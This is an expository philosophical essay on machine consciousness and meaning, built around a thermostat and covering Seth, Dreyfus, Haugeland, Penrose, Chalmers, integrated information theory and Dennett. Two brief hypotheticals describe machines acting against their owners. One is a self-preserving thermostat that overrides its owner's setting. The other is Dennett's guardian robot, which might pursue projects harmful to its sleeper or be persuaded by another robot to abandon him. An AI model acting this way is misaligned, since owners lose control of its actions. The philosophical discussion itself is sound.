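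In his prize-winning essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth calls consciousness "more likely a property of life than of computation". Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, an introduction to an interview with Seth, points out that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. If surgeons replaced your brain cells with chips that copied only the cells' firing, the chips would leave out the rest of what the cells do. This doesn't settle whether the rest matters to experience, since liver cells also have a metabolism and nobody thinks that a liver is conscious.

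Seth does not rule out conscious machines, but he thinks they are unlikely on current trajectories and become more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical reading of the article, notes that he is open to systems that are "in some relevant sense alive". Adding sensors to a thermostat does not make it any more alive, so on his view it does not bring the thermostat any closer to feeling cold.

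In a commentary titled *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner considers Seth's position indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If so, a machine could have them without being alive. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, goes further. It cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. Both commentaries raise the same problem for Seth. Living things metabolise, repair themselves, grow and reproduce, and until Seth can say which of these produces experience, we can't tell whether an engineer could build that property without the others.

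### A robot that can be hurt

Some engineers and neuroscientists would like to give machines the stake in their own survival that Jonas said they lacked. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio complain that researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask "whose goals?" They propose that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as its own overarching goal. Living things pursue this goal through homeostasis, which keeps the body's states within limits compatible with life.

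According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio regard feelings as signals that something needs repair. A machine would therefore have a use for feelings only if it could be harmed and could detect its own internal state. They look to soft robotics for suitable bodies and to deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, for the processing.

Suppose we put a thermostat in a mountain hut and power it with a battery that fails permanently at −20 °C. The thermostat will now stop working for good if the hut gets too cold. But it still controls the temperature exactly as before, and if somebody sets the dial to −25 °C, it will let the hut get cold enough to ruin the battery. We could add a sensor for the battery's temperature that overrides the dial. The device would then protect itself even against its owner's instructions, which is roughly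 what Man and Damasio have in mind.

Jonas could object that the designer chose this goal too. But natural selection gave animals their drive to survive, and we still consider the drive theirs. A stronger objection is that the battery is an ordinary part that anyone can replace, while an organism has to rebuild itself. Engineers could respond by making a robot that found its own fuel, then one that also mended its own skin and eventually made some of its own parts. Having something at stake would then be a matter of degree and depend on how the machine was organised, and engineers could approach Jonas's line step by step. This wouldn't show that the robot felt anything, since a damage signal can start a repair without causing pain.

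### Wheels and an arm are not a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wanted to explain intelligent behaviour, not experience or survival. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he recalls René Descartes's argument that reason can cope with all sorts of situations, while a machine needs a special arrangement of its parts for each one and will eventually meet one it can't handle. Dreyfus thinks this argument has lost much of its force because modern computers can be in so many states. He suggests that people differ from machines by having an "involved, self-moving, material body", not an immaterial soul.

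Dreyfus says that even a computer on wheels, with arms to move things, lacks a body in this sense. For example, if you reach for a glass of water and get milk by mistake, your first sip tastes of neither. You recover by guessing "milk", and you don't consider petrol, because you are at a meal and already half expect certain things. Similarly, a blind man feeling his way with a cane notices the kerb, not the pressure of the cane in his palm. In both cases a general sense of the situation comes first and gives the details their meaning. Dreyfus argues that a computer has to begin with definite details and build up.

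Giving a machine more details doesn't help it decide which ones matter. Dreyfus cites the scientist Satosi Watanabe, who argued that any two objects have the same number of properties in common. With a radiator, a fan heater and a cat, we can count each way of picking out some, all or none of them as a property. This gives eight properties, and each pair of objects shares exactly two: being one of that pair, and being one of the three. By this count, the radiator is as similar to the cat as to the fan heater. We group the two heaters together because we want to warm a room.

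So a thousand extra sensors would make the thermostat's problem worse, since its program would have a thousand more readings to weigh. A chilly person notices the draught under the door without going through a list. Dreyfus thinks that bodily needs direct our attention to what matters. He argues that a list of objectives ranked by importance couldn't replace these needs, because people don't start with such a list, whereas a thermostat has its target before it does anything. We feel restless, try things, and learn what we needed when something satisfies us. A man who falls in love, for example, comes to need a particular woman he didn't need before.

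Dreyfus grants that someone could use components sufficiently like ours to build an artificial agent with a body. He denies only that a digital computer could control such an agent in the right way.

Later events count against part of Dreyfus's case. He wrote that nobody knew how to begin to make a versatile machine that would type what people said to it, at a time when machines could distinguish 20 to 100 sound patterns. Computers now take dictation from strangers, without having bodies. The successful programs learned from huge numbers of examples, so Dreyfus was right to doubt that researchers could write out lists of traits by hand, but wrong to think that only a body could replace the lists for this task. A defender can still say that such programs recognise words without understanding them, but Dreyfus tested a different claim against the machines of his day.

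### Giving a damn

John Haugeland, a philosopher whom Dreyfus influenced, made the claim about understanding. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, he begins with "The box was in the pen", a sentence that troubled early translation programs. A human translator knows that boxes don't usually fit inside fountain pens and concludes that the pen must be a playpen. A program could store the sizes of all three things, but it would still have to work out that size was the relevant fact. With 1,000 stored facts, there are 499,500 pairs to consider and about 166 million groups of three. If the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny and the pen a fountain pen.

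Haugeland doesn't claim that this problem is unsolvable in principle. He also rejects the Chinese room argument, on the same grounds as defenders of the whole-system reply.

Haugeland's own argument starts from the idea that a state can be about something only if it can be right or wrong, and the thing itself must settle which. His example is science, where researchers make claims that experiments could contradict. Someone who didn't "give a damn" about a contradiction couldn't be a scientist. A scientist can usually get theory and observation to agree, but when she can't, she has to face giving up the whole theory. Haugeland thinks the intentionality distinctive of human beings requires both kinds of responsibility, for resolving contradictions and for facing the loss of the theory when they can't be resolved, at least in some people some of the time.

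A thermostat might have two sensors, one reading 15 °C and the other 25 °C. A simple program might average them to 20 °C and leave the furnace as it was. A better one might flag a fault and ignore the less reliable sensor. Haugeland would say that neither program cares which reading is true. Unlike a person, who can refuse to follow a rule because she thinks it is wrong, a computer can't refuse its highest-priority program. Adding another program to check that one doesn't solve the problem, because the computer then can't refuse the new program.

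Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Prospects for AI* connect this with having a self that can be affected by guilt, shame or embarrassment. To translate an embarrassing story well, a translator has to see why it is embarrassing. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies the idea to large language models. It argues that any understanding requires care and the capacity for responsibility, and it criticises "additive" theories, which treat understanding as built up by adding one ability to another.

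Haugeland says little to persuade anyone who disagrees. He dismisses the suggestion that a person who refuses an order is following a higher-priority rule of conscience as absurd "and even vile", which isn't an argument. His standard also seems too high for ordinary belief. A three-year-old who thinks her shoes are under the bed can be wrong, yet she has never had to consider giving up a theory. Haugeland may have described what science needs, or what adults owe one another, without showing that a simple belief needs it too.

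### Plus and quus

James Ross's *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992) defends the most demanding version of the essence view. Ross drew on Aristotle, who argued that the intellect, unlike sight, has no bodily organ. Ross argues that some thinking has a definite form, that no physical process has a form as definite, and that such thinking therefore can't be wholly physical. He allows that it may need a physical medium, as speech does.

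The second step comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982. The puzzle uses a function called quus, which gives the same result as plus if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A calculator that has only handled numbers below 57 has given the right answers for both functions. If it then answers 125 for 68 plus 57, that rules out this version of quus, but not others, such as one that differs from addition starting at 100 million.

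| Numbers | Plus | Quus from 57 | Quus from 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 36 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 | 125 |
| 100,000,000 and 1 | 100,000,001 | 5 | 5 |

A calculator with an eight-digit display cannot accept the last pair. It accepts 10⁸ × 10⁸ = 10¹⁶ pairs of numbers. Entering them all at one pair a second would take more than 300 million years, and the second and fourth columns would still agree on every pair.

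Examining the calculator's circuits isn't enough to establish that it adds, because the same circuits also produce an error message when a result is too long, and they will eventually corrode. To say that the calculator was adding and then failed, we have to know what it was supposed to do, and that comes from its designers. The same is true of a thermostat. We say that it follows the rule "off at or above 20.5 °C", but at 2,000 °C the brass would be liquid and the strip would do nothing useful. The physical properties of the metal don't determine whether the thermostat would then be breaking that rule or following a different rule that applies only below the melting point.

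Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function is being used, but Ross concludes that the machine isn't adding at all, because anything that really adds must be adding and not doing something incompatible with it. He says that machines add "the way puppets walk". More sensors or computing power would only extend the list of results, and by his argument no list, even an infinite one, would be enough. Other physical changes wouldn't help either, since Ross would consider even an exact copy of a brain's causal powers, which would satisfy Searle, just another physical process.

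The obvious reply is that people are in the same position. You have done only a finite number of sums, you make mistakes, and you will die before you reach most numbers. Kripke first raised the puzzle about people. If you answer that you learned a rule, such as counting out one heap, then the other, then both together, the sceptic can ask what makes your "counting" mean counting rather than a procedure that agrees with it only for heaps you could ever encounter.

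Ross gives two answers to the reply that our thoughts have no definite form and that we only simulate addition. The first is that its consequences are unacceptable. Valid reasoning has to work in every case that has the same form, so if our thoughts have no definite form, nobody has ever reasoned validly and there is no logic or mathematics. The second is that the reply is self-defeating. To say that we only simulate addition, you must have addition in mind, and that is already a thought of the definite kind you are denying.

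These answers work against someone who says that people never add. They are weaker against someone who says that people and calculators both add, and that adding never required anything inside the adder to exclude every rival function. On this view, we add because we belong to a practice in which 125 is the correct answer to 68 plus 57, and people who keep saying 5 get corrected. Ross would answer that this makes addition too indefinite for mathematics, but he needs to explain how an immaterial thought does better. Kripke's sceptic lets us search a person's whole mind, not only the brain, and still finds nothing that determines that the person means plus. Ross says that the whole function is present in a single thought, which his argument needs, but he doesn't explain how this is possible.

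Ross faces the same problem when his criterion is tested for fairness. Larry Hauser's *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* argues that we must apply any criterion of thinking to people and machines alike, and that a criterion fails if it implies that people don't think or that we can't tell whether they do. Ross says that people pass his test because we are certain that we add. But each of us can have that certainty only about our own case, at most. We judge other people's sums as we judge a calculator's, by the answers and the method used to get them. Philosophers still debate Ross's argument. *Kripke, Ross, and the immaterial aspects of thought* (2013) defended it at length, and Peter Dillard published a response the next year.

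### A sentence that the program never prints

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose also appealed to mathematics, but he treated the mind as physical. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that no computation can reproduce mathematical understanding. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had published a similar argument in 1961. Both arguments rely on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

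A program can start from some axioms of arithmetic, apply fixed rules and print one theorem after another. Gödel found a way to code statements about what such a program prints as statements about whole numbers. This let him construct an arithmetical sentence that is true if and only if the program never prints it.

1. Suppose that a program F prints every arithmetical truth that human mathematicians could ever establish, and nothing false.
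2. Gödel's method gives us a sentence G that is true exactly if F never prints G.
3. If F printed G, then G would be false, and F prints nothing false. So F never prints G.
4. G is therefore true.
5. We have just established G, so by the first step F must print it. But F never does.
6. So there is no such program as F.

A faster computer would print the same list sooner. A programmer could add G to the axioms, but the new program would have its own unprintable sentence, and so on for ever. Penrose did not think sensors would help either, because a larger computation could simulate the sensors and the surroundings they respond to. A computer can also calculate the bend of a thermostat's metal strip to any desired precision, so for Penrose the thermostat has nothing that a program lacks.

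Hilary Putnam gave what became the standard rebuttal in 1960. We can conclude that G is true only if we know that F is sound, meaning that it prints nothing false. If F were the program that our own brains run, it might be too long and complicated for anyone to check. We could then establish only that G is true *if* F never contradicts itself, and F can print that conditional statement too. Mathematicians have also been wrong about things that seemed certain. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms that looked obvious to him, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him in a letter that they led to a contradiction.

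Penrose replied that mathematicians find and correct such errors, and that the argument concerns what they can establish in principle. In his second book he also tried to avoid the separate step of checking F by having a mathematician suppose that she is F and reason from there. David Chalmers answered in 1995 that this version assumes we know our own reasoning is sound, and that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction, whether or not we are computers. The Gödel argument therefore leaves it possible that we are a program, but shows that if we are a sound one, we can't know both which program we are and that it is sound.

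Penrose believed that understanding requires a physical process that no computer can calculate. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he located it in quantum events inside microtubules, tiny protein tubes in nerve cells. A device that exploited the same physics might understand, so somebody could in principle build this essence into a machine. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states involved would last less than a ten-trillionth of a second, whereas a nerve cell takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed the figures, but nobody has shown that any process in the brain is beyond computation.

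### Where each critic locates the essence

The critics disagree about what the thermostat is missing, and also about whether anyone could supply it.

| Critic | What the thermostat lacks | What this is needed for | Could anyone add it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas and Thompson | a need to keep itself in being | having purposes | yes, if the machine had to maintain itself |
| Seth | life, or something close to it | experience | possibly, in a life-like machine |
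| Dreyfus | a body with skills and needs | flexible intelligence | yes, with parts enough like ours |
| Haugeland | caring whether it is right, and taking responsibility | understanding and human intentionality | not by computation |
| Ross | thought of a definite form | reasoning and all other thought | not by anything wholly physical |
| Penrose | a physical process that no computer can calculate | mathematical understanding | yes, with the right physics |

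## Chalmers and Tononi: whether simple devices have experience

Whether a thermostat feels anything is a separate question from whether it believes anything, since a device might have one capacity without the other. McCarthy ascribed beliefs to his thermostat but no feelings. A newborn baby in a cold room probably feels cold without having any beliefs about the temperature. David Chalmers built much of his philosophy on this distinction. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, he expects cognitive science to explain abilities such as telling stimuli apart and reporting on one's own states, perhaps after a century or two of work. He calls these the easy problems. The hard problem is why being in those states also feels like something. Because he treats the two problems separately, he can suggest that a thermostat might have experience even though it can't think.

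### From people down to the thermostat

The philosopher Dan Lloyd had proposed a small artificial neural network as a model of conscious experience. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers, partly teasing, called it faint-hearted to stop there and asked what it is like to be a thermostat. Like the network, a thermostat takes an input, transforms it in a simple way and produces an output. Lloyd thought it important that a network can store several pieces of information in the same units at once. Chalmers replied that a "superthermostat" with two units could probably do that too, but that the simplest experiences shouldn't need it. He imagined a traumatised creature that could no longer sense any difference except between hot and cold, but would still have experiences.

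Chalmers thought that Lloyd had gone wrong but had also made a deep observation, that it is hard to name an ability that experience requires and a thermostat lacks. It can't be the ability to describe one's experiences, because dogs have experiences and can't describe them, and it probably isn't the ability to think about them either. The essential part of seeing colours seems to be that the brain distinguishes them and uses the distinction to control behaviour, and very simple systems do something similar.

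Chalmers objects to the view that experience appears once a system is complex enough. He argues that complexity never matters in itself. Living things must be complex to adapt and reproduce, and anyone who thinks experience needs complexity should likewise say what the complexity makes possible. He thinks Lloyd was wrong to expect a model of processing to explain why the processing comes with experience at all, and a bigger network wouldn't explain it either.

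Chalmers makes a more serious proposal in the manuscript of *The Conscious Mind* (1995, published 1996), where he suggests that information has two aspects, one physical and one experienced. He treats information as a difference that makes a difference. A light switch can stop at any height, but the lamp responds only to whether the switch is above or below a certain point, so the switch has just two states that affect the lamp differently. His reason for the proposal is that our experiences form patterns of the same kind. Colours as we see them vary along three dimensions, and something in the visual system must vary along the same three, or we couldn't match and compare colours as we do.

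Since nearly everything carries information in this sense, nearly everything might have experience. To see whether that is absurd, Chalmers moves down a scale of animals. Few people doubt that dogs, or even mice, have experiences. A mouse can distinguish fewer things than we can, so its experience is probably simpler, and that of lizards, fish and slugs simpler still. If experience stopped at some point on this scale, it would either vanish abruptly from a creature that still perceived a good deal or fade faster than perception did. He finds it at least as natural that experience and perception get simpler together, down to a system that makes only one or two distinctions, such as a thermostat.

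Chalmers's thermostat can heat the room, cool it or do nothing, and he supposes that each state comes with a different experience. We might picture a field that is all black, all white or all grey, but he warns that even this is too rich because it has the layout of a visual field. He means an inarticulate "flash" of experience, without concepts. He does not claim that a thermostat can think, and he says it is neither intelligent nor aware of itself.

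On this proposal, more sensors would enrich a device's experience only if their readings made a difference to something. The ten-switch thermostat still affects the furnace in only two ways, as it did with one switch. If each switch also controlled a separate lamp, all 1,024 combinations of readings would have different effects, and the device might have a more complex experience to match. Chalmers wouldn't expect it to resemble ours. He says that any experience a compact disc player had would probably be a "flat" structure of bits.

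Chalmers regards it as an open question whether experience is everywhere. He is much more confident that experience is something over and above the physical facts. He suggests that perhaps only information that a system amplifies or processes in some other special way has an experienced side, or that simple systems may have only the ingredients of experience, which he calls protophenomenal properties. He suspects that some restriction may well apply, but that thermostats might still meet it.

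Anyone who finds it crazy that a thermostat could have experience has to explain what it lacks that people have. Seth would say life, though Chalmers doubts that being alive matters in principle. Still, our failure to see where experience stops between people and thermostats is only weak evidence that it doesn't stop.

### Searle's and Brette's objections

The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, reports that Searle rejected such theories because they ascribe consciousness to things we don't intuitively consider conscious. Searle had objected to McCarthy's thermostat in much the same way, but the objection is weaker here because whether a thermostat feels anything doesn't depend on how we use a word, as the dispute with McCarthy did. We also can't observe the answer, so our intuition could be mistaken. Brette doesn't accept Searle's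 objection either, although he too doubts that thermostats are conscious.

Brette's first reason comes from the television comedy *Bewitched*. When Samantha twitches her nose, everybody else freezes until she twitches it again, and they don't notice a gap. Brette infers that they experienced nothing while frozen, and therefore that a device can't have an experience just by being in a fixed state such as "cold". Chalmers shares the intuition that experience requires some activity, though he says he doesn't know whether it is right. If it is, the thermostat has no experience while its contact stays open, but it might have one when the strip moves and the contact closes.

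Brette also argues that a thermostat can't be conscious of temperature. Someone could replace its sensor with a random number generator and the rest of the device would work as before, so only an outside observer can connect its states with temperature. A reader of his post replied that an electric current in the visual part of the brain makes a person see a flash, which is an experience even though there is no light. Brette's argument therefore counts against the claim that a thermostat feels *cold*, but Chalmers proposes only that its states feel different from one another.

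Brette then imagines what a tiny scientist inside the thermostat could find out. She would see a single signal going on and off. If she could also choose when to run the furnace and remember what happened, she would discover that the signal changes some time after she acts, and takes longer to change back the longer she has run the furnace. She would have worked out something like the concept of temperature, which would require a memory and a choice of action but no extra sensors.

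### What extra sensors do to integrated information

Under integrated information theory, the question of what more sensors would add has a definite answer. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed the theory in 2004, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*. The theory identifies consciousness with information that a system has as a whole and not merely in its separate parts, and measures this information as Φ (phi).

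Tononi begins with a person facing a screen that turns on and off. The person says "light" or "dark", and a photodiode, a simple light detector, signals the same thing. The photodiode has only two possible states, so being in one rules out only the other, which amounts to one bit of information. When the person sees a lit blank screen, they rule out the dark screen and also a red one, a face, and every frame of every film they might have been watching.

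A camera's sensor chip with a million photodiodes, each either on or off, has 2¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 301,030 digits. If only the number of possible states mattered, the camera would surpass us. But the chip's Φ is zero, because no photodiode affects any other. If we cut the chip into a million pieces and left each piece facing its own part of the scene, every piece would respond just as before, so the whole chip has no information beyond what the pieces have separately.

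Researchers have defined Φ in several ways. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, restates an early version that we can work out by hand. Divide a system into two parts, A and B. Hold B in its present state, set A at random, and measure in bits how uncertain this makes B's next state. This is the effective information from A to B, or EI(A→B). Do the same in the other direction and add the two:

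Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

A large system has many possible cuts. Its Φ is the value at its weakest cut, where the least information crosses in proportion to the size of the smaller part. Two units have only one cut. If each unit can be on or off, the results are:

| Arrangement | EI from unit 1 to unit 2 | EI from unit 2 to unit 1 | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit affects the other | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
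| Unit 2 copies unit 1, which ignores unit 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Each unit copies the other | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Two photodiodes in a camera are like the first pair. In the last pair, setting either unit at random makes the other equally likely to be in either state next, which gives one bit of information in each direction. The middle pair is roughly a thermostat, in which a strip sets a switch. Aaronson notes that thermostats get a small Φ on definitions of this kind, and that Tononi readily accepts that they have a small amount of consciousness.

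Version 3.0 of the theory, from 2014, is stricter. A reader of Brette's post pointed out that it would give the thermostat no consciousness, because signals pass through it in only one direction. Brette replied that the thermostat also interacts with its surroundings. The switch does affect the strip through the furnace and the air. But if consciousness depends on that loop, any experience belongs to the whole heated room rather than to the thermostat.

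On the early definition, the ten-switch thermostat has a lower Φ than the plain one, which had 1 bit. If any switch is open, we can cut away one of the others and lose nothing, so Φ for the whole device is zero. When all ten are closed, Φ is about 0.02 bits. To raise Φ, an engineer would have to make the sensors affect one another, which changes the complexity of organisation and not only the complexity of amount.

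Tononi finds support for this in the brain. Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me* quotes a passage in which Tononi compares the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion nerve cells, with the cerebral cortex, which has about 16 billion. The cerebellum's basic modules have no sideways connections to one another. Removing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness, while removing the cortex eliminates it.

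More computing power from ordinary hardware doesn't help either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory requires physical integration, not merely functional integration. Φ therefore depends on which physical components affect which others, not on what the program represents. If a thermostat's chip simulated an entire brain, each simulated nerve cell might affect thousands of others, but each transistor would still affect only the few components wired to it, as it did when the chip was comparing two temperatures. A faster chip with the same wiring would go through the same steps in less time. Aaronson adds that electronic devices tend to be highly modular, which lowers their Φ.

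Tononi and Chalmers disagree about whether functional organisation is enough for experience. Chalmers holds that any system with the same functional organisation as a brain, in enough detail, has the same experiences. In Pylyshyn's case, where chips replace your brain cells, both men could expect you to remain conscious, provided that the chips affected one another just as the cells had. If one ordinary computer that simulated your brain replaced it instead, only Chalmers could expect you to remain conscious. Tononi has continued to work on such cases, most recently with Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*.

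### The conscious grid

If Φ is the amount of consciousness, anything with a higher Φ than a brain is more conscious than a person. Aaronson looks for a simple system with a Φ that high. He takes a list of n numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and calculates the polynomial's value at n points. However the system is divided in two, changing the inputs on one side affects the outputs on the other as much as possible. Compact discs and DVDs rely on calculations of this kind to correct errors.

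This system has a technical problem. All its cuts tie for weakest, and the definition doesn't specify which one to use. Aaronson breaks the tie by calculating only half of the values and repeating each one. If each number can take p different values, this gives

Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

which is half of all the information the system can hold. With n at about 10¹⁴, he says, Φ would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain, although the system does nothing that we would call intelligent. He also finds it worrying that he got a high score by making the system mix its inputs *less*.

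Tononi replied and accepted the conclusion. According to Aaronson, Tononi added that the example didn't need to be so elaborate, because a large enough square grid of XOR gates, which are simple logic circuits, would also be conscious. A square grid of n gates has a Φ of about √n. A grid of a million gates, with 1,000 on each side, therefore has a Φ of about 1,000, because a cut down the middle severs about 1,000 connections. If the same gates were arranged in a line, a single cut would split them in half, so Φ would be tiny however long the line was.

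Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, points out that the grid can have this Φ when every gate is at zero and nothing is changing, so it would be conscious in the condition that Brette thinks rules out experience. Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, notes that a simple grid with ten times your brain's Φ would have ten times your "amount" of consciousness. It is hard to know what that could mean. The grid might see a wall ten times as vividly as you do, or in ten times as much detail, or neither.

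Tononi answers that common sense once told people the sun went round the earth, and that we should judge a theory of consciousness by established facts, such as those about the cerebellum. He also tries to make the idea of a conscious grid seem less strange. When you look at a blank wall, you are aware of countless positions, each to the left or right of others and nearer to some than to others. He thinks a physical structure must account for all these relations, and that a grid's connections have the right form to do so.

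Aaronson replies that the experience of seeing a wall is no evidence about whether a wall has experiences. He compares Φ to a new thermometer on which boiling water is colder than ice. We would reject the thermometer, because cases such as boiling water and ice fix what we mean by "hot". He thinks clear cases also fix what we mean by "conscious", such as ourselves, who are conscious, and toasters, which are not. He also asks how Tononi can know that the cerebellum has no consciousness of its own if intuition is no guide to whether a grid is conscious.

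That question is the most damaging because the evidence from brains covers only the experience of people who can report it. People who have lost the cerebellum can say that they are still conscious, but the cerebellum can't report whether it has any experience of its own. The evidence supports Tononi's claim that connections matter more than the number of cells, but it doesn't justify applying Φ to grids and thermostats, which can't report anything. Aaronson allows that a high Φ may be one of several things that consciousness requires. If so, a thermostat with a low Φ would have no experience, and a grid with a high Φ might have none either.

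### A test on 256 people

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues tested integrated information theory against a rival, global neuronal workspace theory (*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, *Nature*, 2025). According to the rival theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a leading part. Tononi and his colleagues expect consciousness to depend mainly on areas towards the back. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance with neutral researchers on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Only the neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

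The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes while watching for particular targets. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which follows changes in blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

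Some of the results fitted Tononi's theory. In the electrode recordings, activity at the back of the brain indicated with more than 95% accuracy whether somebody was seeing a face or an object, compared with about 70% for the prefrontal cortex. Adding the prefrontal data to the rest didn't improve accuracy. A few sites at the back also stayed active for as long as the image was visible.

But the theory's supporters had predicted that visual areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the image, because they think the connections between areas help determine what the experience is like. The researchers found no lasting synchrony. Ferrante and colleagues call this the most direct challenge to the theory, though they note that only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas. Information about which way a face was turned also faded after half a second,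 although the face was still visible.

The workspace theory did no better. Its supporters expected a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but in the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded that pattern. The researchers also found nothing in prefrontal activity that indicated which particular face or object a person was seeing.

Nobody measured Φ in this experiment. The number of ways to cut a system in two roughly doubles with each added unit, so 20 units already allow 524,287 cuts, and a brain has billions of cells. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly. They tested proposals about where and when consciousness occurs in the human brain, and a supporter could revise those proposals while keeping the mathematics. The failed prediction is a reason to trust the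 theory less, but even a complete success would not have shown whether a thermostat has experience.

Researchers still disagree about the results. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on how to measure consciousness, reports that neither theory's central prediction held up fully and that supporters of the workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan tests on monkeys and mice. Another plan, *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, concerns the small patch of each eye's field of view where the eye has no light receptors. If Tononi is right, differences in how nerve cells connect should distort the space that people see there, even when the cells are inactive. This experiment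 is the closest of these to the silent grid, because it tests whether connections can shape experience without any activity passing through them.

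## Whether a machine's states can mean anything apart from its users

We can ask whether a thermostat's states mean anything without first settling whether it has experiences. Suppose that everyone who designed, sold or owned the enriched thermostat disappears. The strip still bends as the living room cools, the boiler still comes on, and the device still sends orders to a fuel dealer who will never answer. The question is whether the thermostat's states are still about the room.

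A device might need people only to give it meaning at the start, or it might need them to keep supplying that meaning. An inscription in a forgotten language got its meaning from its writers, and we would normally say it still has that meaning, although nobody alive can read it. A thermostat might likewise keep the meaning its makers gave it after they are gone. But that meaning would still be derived, not original.

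### The coin machine in Panama

In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), Dennett considers a soft-drink machine built in the United States to accept quarters. Inserting a quarter puts its mechanism into a state he calls Q. A metal slug of the right size and weight also produces Q, and we say that the machine has made a mistake. The disjunction problem here is whether Q means "quarter" or "quarter or slug". This is easy to settle for a vending machine, where Q means "quarter" because the machine's makers and owners want quarters.

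Then someone ships the machine to Panama, where its new owner wants it to collect quarter-balboas. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. The two coins have different designs but the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition, so the machine accepts both.

| What the machine accepts | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | correct | mistake |
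| Panamanian quarter-balboa | mistake | correct |
| Metal slug | mistake | mistake |

Nobody has altered the machine, yet different acceptances now count as mistakes. Dennett agrees with Millikan that the meaning of the state in Panama depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something once somebody notices how useful the machine is. Dennett also imagines giving the machine a counter that stands at 1,435,792 after ten years in America. The counter would record the machine's past, but it's hard to see how this could settle what the next acceptance means.

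So the person who puts the machine to work decides what its state means, at least to begin with. But Dennett doesn't treat that decision as final. He thinks what a thing does well is a better guide to its future function than what its maker said about it. Someone trying to make a pocket watch, for example, might produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. On this view, a stranger who found the empty house in Winnipeg could still work out that the thermostat was for heating it.

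Fodor, Searle and Dretske could accept nearly all of this, because they think a vending machine has only derived intentionality. Dennett recalls that when he first proposed the example in a discussion, Fodor called it irrelevant because Searle was right about artifacts. They disagree with Dennett about people. Suppose that someone moves Jones, without his knowledge, to a planet that has schmorses, which look just like horses but belong to a different species. When Jones looks out of the window and sees one, he might wrongly believe that he is seeing a horse, or rightly believe that he is seeing a schmorse. A believer in original intentionality says that there is a fact about which state Jones is in, however hard it is to discover. Dennett says that we should interpret Jones by the same practical rules as the coin machine, and that there is no such fact if those rules don't settle the question.

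McCarthy (1986) wrote to Dennett that such examples are misleading because they are rare. A device has two equally good interpretations only when its task has some symmetry, as with two coins of the same size and weight. Extending his comparison with ciphers, McCarthy said that a reasonably elaborate robot would have only one good interpretation.

That may well be true, but a coded message has a single solution because somebody wrote it. McCarthy himself says that objects produced by neither design nor natural selection almost never have an interesting interpretation. If a robot's behaviour fitted only one interpretation, we would know what its states meant, but not whether they had that meaning independently of the engineers who built it.

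### A robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett's other example is a machine whose owner can't tell it what to do. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can survive only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after the capsule for four hundred years. You could build a fixed installation in a good location, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a freeway there. So you build a giant robot that can look for energy and avoid danger, and you go to sleep inside it.

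The robot has to make its own plans while you sleep. If other people use robots this way, yours will have to compete with theirs for fuel and water, or form alliances with them. It will need to monitor its own states, and it could tell you what it takes them to mean. It may begin projects that last a century, some of them bad for you. Another robot might persuade it to abandon you and serve some other cause.

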